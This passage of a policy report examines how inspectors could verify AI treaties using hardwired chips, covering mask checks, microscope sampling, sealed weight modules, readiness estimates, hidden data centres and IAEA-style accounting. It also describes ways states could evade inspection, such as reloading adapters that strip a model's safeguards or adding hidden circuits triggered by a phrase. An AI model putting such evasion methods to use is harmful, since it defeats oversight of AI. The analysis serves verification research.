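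Harack and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't rely on the AI chip. Devices in the network would record hashes of all the traffic. The owner would later reveal the data inside a neutral data centre that both states had built and secured. The hashes would prove that the data was genuine, and programs there would check it against the rules and report only the result. The network devices don't need to be as fast as an AI chip, so the states could make them together in an older, simpler process.

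### Comparing a hardwired chip with its masks

The weights of a hardwired chip can't change after manufacture, so inspectors could check the model's identity at the factory. No published test of such an inspection has established how well it would work, but the manufacturing process suggests these steps:

1. The developer gives the inspectors the approved weights, or access to them in a neutral data centre.
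2. The inspectors rerun the software that turns weights into wiring, and compare the result with the mask shop's file.
3. They compare the finished masks with that file, as mask shops already do to find defects.
4. They count the wafers that the factory makes with those masks, and seal the masks between orders.
5. They pick finished chips at random and photograph part of each under a microscope.

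The last step could be far quicker than reading out a whole model. One square millimetre of Taalas's HC1 holds about 9.8 million weights. A different model would almost certainly differ somewhere in that patch. With 10-nanometre pixels and a microscope that records 10 million of them per second, one layer of the patch takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{nm}^2 / (10\ \text{nm})^2}{10^7\ \text{pixels per second}} = 1{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

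or about 17 minutes. Imaging both custom layers on 300 chips would take a week, plus the slower work of preparing the samples. If 1% of all the chips contained a different model, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Harack and colleagues know of no way to image an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors could therefore examine only a sample, and would never see inside the chips that stay in service. Sampling could still catch a violator who wants a lot of unapproved computing power, because they would have to substitute many chips.

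Inspectors could test working chips by sending them prompts. With random token selection switched off, chips made from the same masks should give identical answers, which inspectors could compare with those from a simulation of the approved model. They could also measure speed, since a GPU disguised as an HC1 would be conspicuously slow when serving a single user. Neither test would find a hidden circuit that activates only when the input contains a certain phrase.

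Checking the chip this way conflicts with keeping the model secret. If inspectors photographed a random patch on each of the 300 chips, the pictures together would reveal about 31% of the weights. Photographing the same patch every time would reveal only 0.1%, but a cheat could then make that patch look right. Camouflage that hides the pattern from thieves would also hide it from inspectors. Models with published weights, such as Llama, avoid this conflict because their weights are not secret.

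Exclusivity is the strongest argument for hardwired chips. To train a model with backpropagation, a computer has to send errors backwards through each layer as well as sending data forwards:

$$\text{forwards: } y = Wx \qquad \text{backwards: } e_x = W^{\mathsf{T}} e_y$$

Here $e_y$ is the error at the layer's output, $e_x$ is the error at its input, and $W^{\mathsf{T}}$ is the weight matrix with rows and columns swapped. A chip like HC1 has wiring only for the forward calculation and also couldn't store improved main weights, so it can't train a new model of its own kind, whatever software the owner loads. It can still help train one elsewhere through distillation.

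### What a sealed module could vouch for

A secure weight module could sign a statement that certain weights had entered it and that nobody had opened the enclosure since. If the module could never release the weights, inspectors could count the running copies of a model by counting modules. This is also an inference, since nobody has built such a module.

The statement would apply only to the copy inside. The developer could keep another copy on a disk, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a piece of data. Evidence of custody is therefore much stronger if it starts on the machines that trained the model.

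Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this. As the finished weights leave the training machines, the hardware encrypts them with two keys, one from each side, so neither side can read them alone. The encrypted file goes to the neutral data centre, where programs test the model. The inspecting side then hands over its key. The owner can't use the model until then, which gives it an incentive to cooperate.

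In that proposal, however, the owner ends up with a readable copy of the weights. The two sides could instead send the weights straight from the neutral data centre into sealed modules, so that no readable copy existed outside protected hardware. This combination looks sensible, but it would depend on tamper resistance at every stage.

### How soon the methods could be ready

| Assessment | What its writers consider possible | Time needed |
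|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Checking rules on data-centre computation is impossible today but achievable with serious effort | About five years |
| O’Gara and colleagues | Signed usage reports, cluster checks, location checks and chip licences all need more research, especially on tampering | Several years for major changes to chip designs |
| Ansari | Physical inspection works now and chip registries could follow soon, but attestation that resists states needs research | 6 to 8 years or more for the methods a treaty most needs |
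| Scher | Whistleblowing and intelligence work can start now, but checking how chips are used needs significant research | No estimate |

The five-year and eight-year figures differ mainly because they are for different hardware. Harack and colleagues rely on the confidential computing in existing chips or on new network devices, which they think companies might design and deploy in as little as several months of focused work. Ansari's longer figure is for features inside new AI chips, and includes 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones.

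If work started in 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034 by Ansari's figures. Ansari also estimates that chip manufacturing might become too widespread for a few countries to impose such features by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. All these dates are rough, because the readiness ratings are, as Ansari acknowledges, one author's reading of the literature, and the five-year estimate assumes that governments make a serious effort, which they had not begun to do when Harack and colleagues wrote.

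Inspecting hardwired chips would need less new technology, because counting chips and examining masks are familiar industrial tasks. But a state would first have to buy such chips in large numbers, and by late 2026 Taalas had publicly shown only one small model in silicon.

### Chips that nobody declared

These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computing power. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones.

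Public information fills only part of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It was looking for large sites, so a thorough search could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips still have no known owner.

Hardwired chips would be harder to find because they do so much with so little power. Taalas's air-cooled server holds ten HC1 cards and draws 2,500 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. One megawatt therefore runs

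$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{W}}{2{,}500\ \text{W}} \times 10 = 4{,}000\ \text{cards}$$

At Taalas's claimed speed, these cards produce 68 million tokens per second, enough to give 1.4 million people 50 tokens per second each. Cooling the building would take some of the megawatt, but the site would still be a tenth the size of the smallest that analysts reliably find in satellite images. A hospital can also draw a megawatt. Analysts recognise data centres in these images mainly by their cooling equipment, and an owner who spread the 400 servers over a few office buildings might need little more than ordinary air conditioning.

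A large model would be more worrying than HC1's small one. Each copy of DeepSeek R1 would need about 84 chips of HC1's capacity, and a megawatt would run 47 copies. Nobody has built such a set of chips, but if someone did, power use and heat would give inspectors only weak evidence of it.

The hidden chips couldn't train a new model, so they would break an agreement that limited use but not one that limited only training. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for a ban on AI research, partly because capable models could do the banned research there.

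The factory is a better place to look, but inspectors would need a record of every wafer. If only a handful of chips are defective, 4,000 chips fit on about 64 wafers. Factories move wafers in boxes of 25, so these would fit in three boxes, which would be easy to miss among the thousands that a large factory handles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 offers a precedent for monitoring a factory's output. Under it, the United States used special equipment to check missiles as they left a Soviet plant. Harack and colleagues note that development of this equipment began years before the treaty.

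Fewer than two dozen sites could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to Ansari. If designers learned to build useful hardwired models with older processes, inspectors would have many more factories to watch.

### Counting chips like nuclear material

Proposals for checking AI agreements often refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there. For hardwired chips, the same sum would be

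$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{made} - \text{shipped} - \text{destroyed} - \text{stock counted}$$

The "destroyed" entry is the weak one, because a factory could record working chips as faulty and smuggle them out. If it made a million chips and reported 200,000 as rejects, 4,000 of those could be working chips and the sum would still come to zero. They would be only 2% of the rejects, but enough to fill the one-megawatt site above. Inspectors would have to test the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

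Ansari finds similarities between nuclear material and advanced chips. Both have civilian and military uses, cost a lot to produce and come from a few suppliers. Hardwired chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium powder, because inspectors can count the chips one by one but have to weigh the powder. A registry could identify each chip by a secret key. Harack and colleagues also mention a cheaper method for occasional inspections, sticking glitter on the hardware and photographing the pattern.

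The comparison with nuclear inspections has other limits. Border detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, but a chip in a suitcase emits nothing unusual. The IAEA works only with the consent of its members and can't force a state to comply. The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build, and AI has so far changed much faster than that.

Ansari adds that people can copy model weights but not plutonium. Hardwiring the weights into a chip stops the chip's owner from copying them, but the developer and the factory still can. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the number of chips needed for a dangerous task may fall every time somebody trains a more efficient model.

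Ansari draws one encouraging lesson from nuclear inspections. The hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces inspectors can find later. A state could take apart and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more about sabotage at the designer or the factory, which could affect an entire production run.

### Adapters, added circuits and ordinary GPUs

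An adapter is the easiest way to defeat a check of the masks. The owner of an HC1 could clear its adapters before an inspection and reload them afterwards. The main weights would still match the declaration, even if an adapter had removed the model's safeguards. A designer could require signed adapters, or have the chip report a signed hash of its adapter, but either remedy would require the secret keys and tamper resistance that mask inspection seemed to make unnecessary. Leaving out the adapter memory would be safer, but then nobody could correct a fault in the model.

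A factory could also add a circuit outside the layers that hold the weights, and photographs of HC1's two custom layers would not show it. The parties could jointly supervise the design and manufacture of the whole chip, but Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance from companies such as TSMC and NVIDIA, whose trade secrets would be at risk.

Small, efficient chips are also likely to end up in vehicles, drones and other equipment outside data centres. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for checking compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. An army might let inspectors count its chips at the factory but would be far less willing to let them open its drones.

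The most serious gap is that inspecting hardwired chips would not reveal training on ordinary GPUs. A state could let inspectors examine all its hardwired chips and still train a forbidden model on GPUs elsewhere. Research needs surprisingly few GPUs. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Any agreement that limits training therefore has to cover programmable chips as well.

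Hardwired chips could make such an agreement easier to accept. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors switch off any hardware whose use they can't verify. Governments would be reluctant to let them switch off GPUs that hospitals and businesses depend on. If those users could move to hardwired chips with approved models, a state could shut down many of its GPUs without losing the AI services they rely on. The chips' biggest commercial weakness, that their models become outdated, would also matter less if nobody were allowed to train better ones. This is an inference, and it assumes that manufacturers can put models much larger than HC1's into silicon. Scientists would still need GPUs for work such as climate simulation, and inspectors would have to monitor all of those GPUs.
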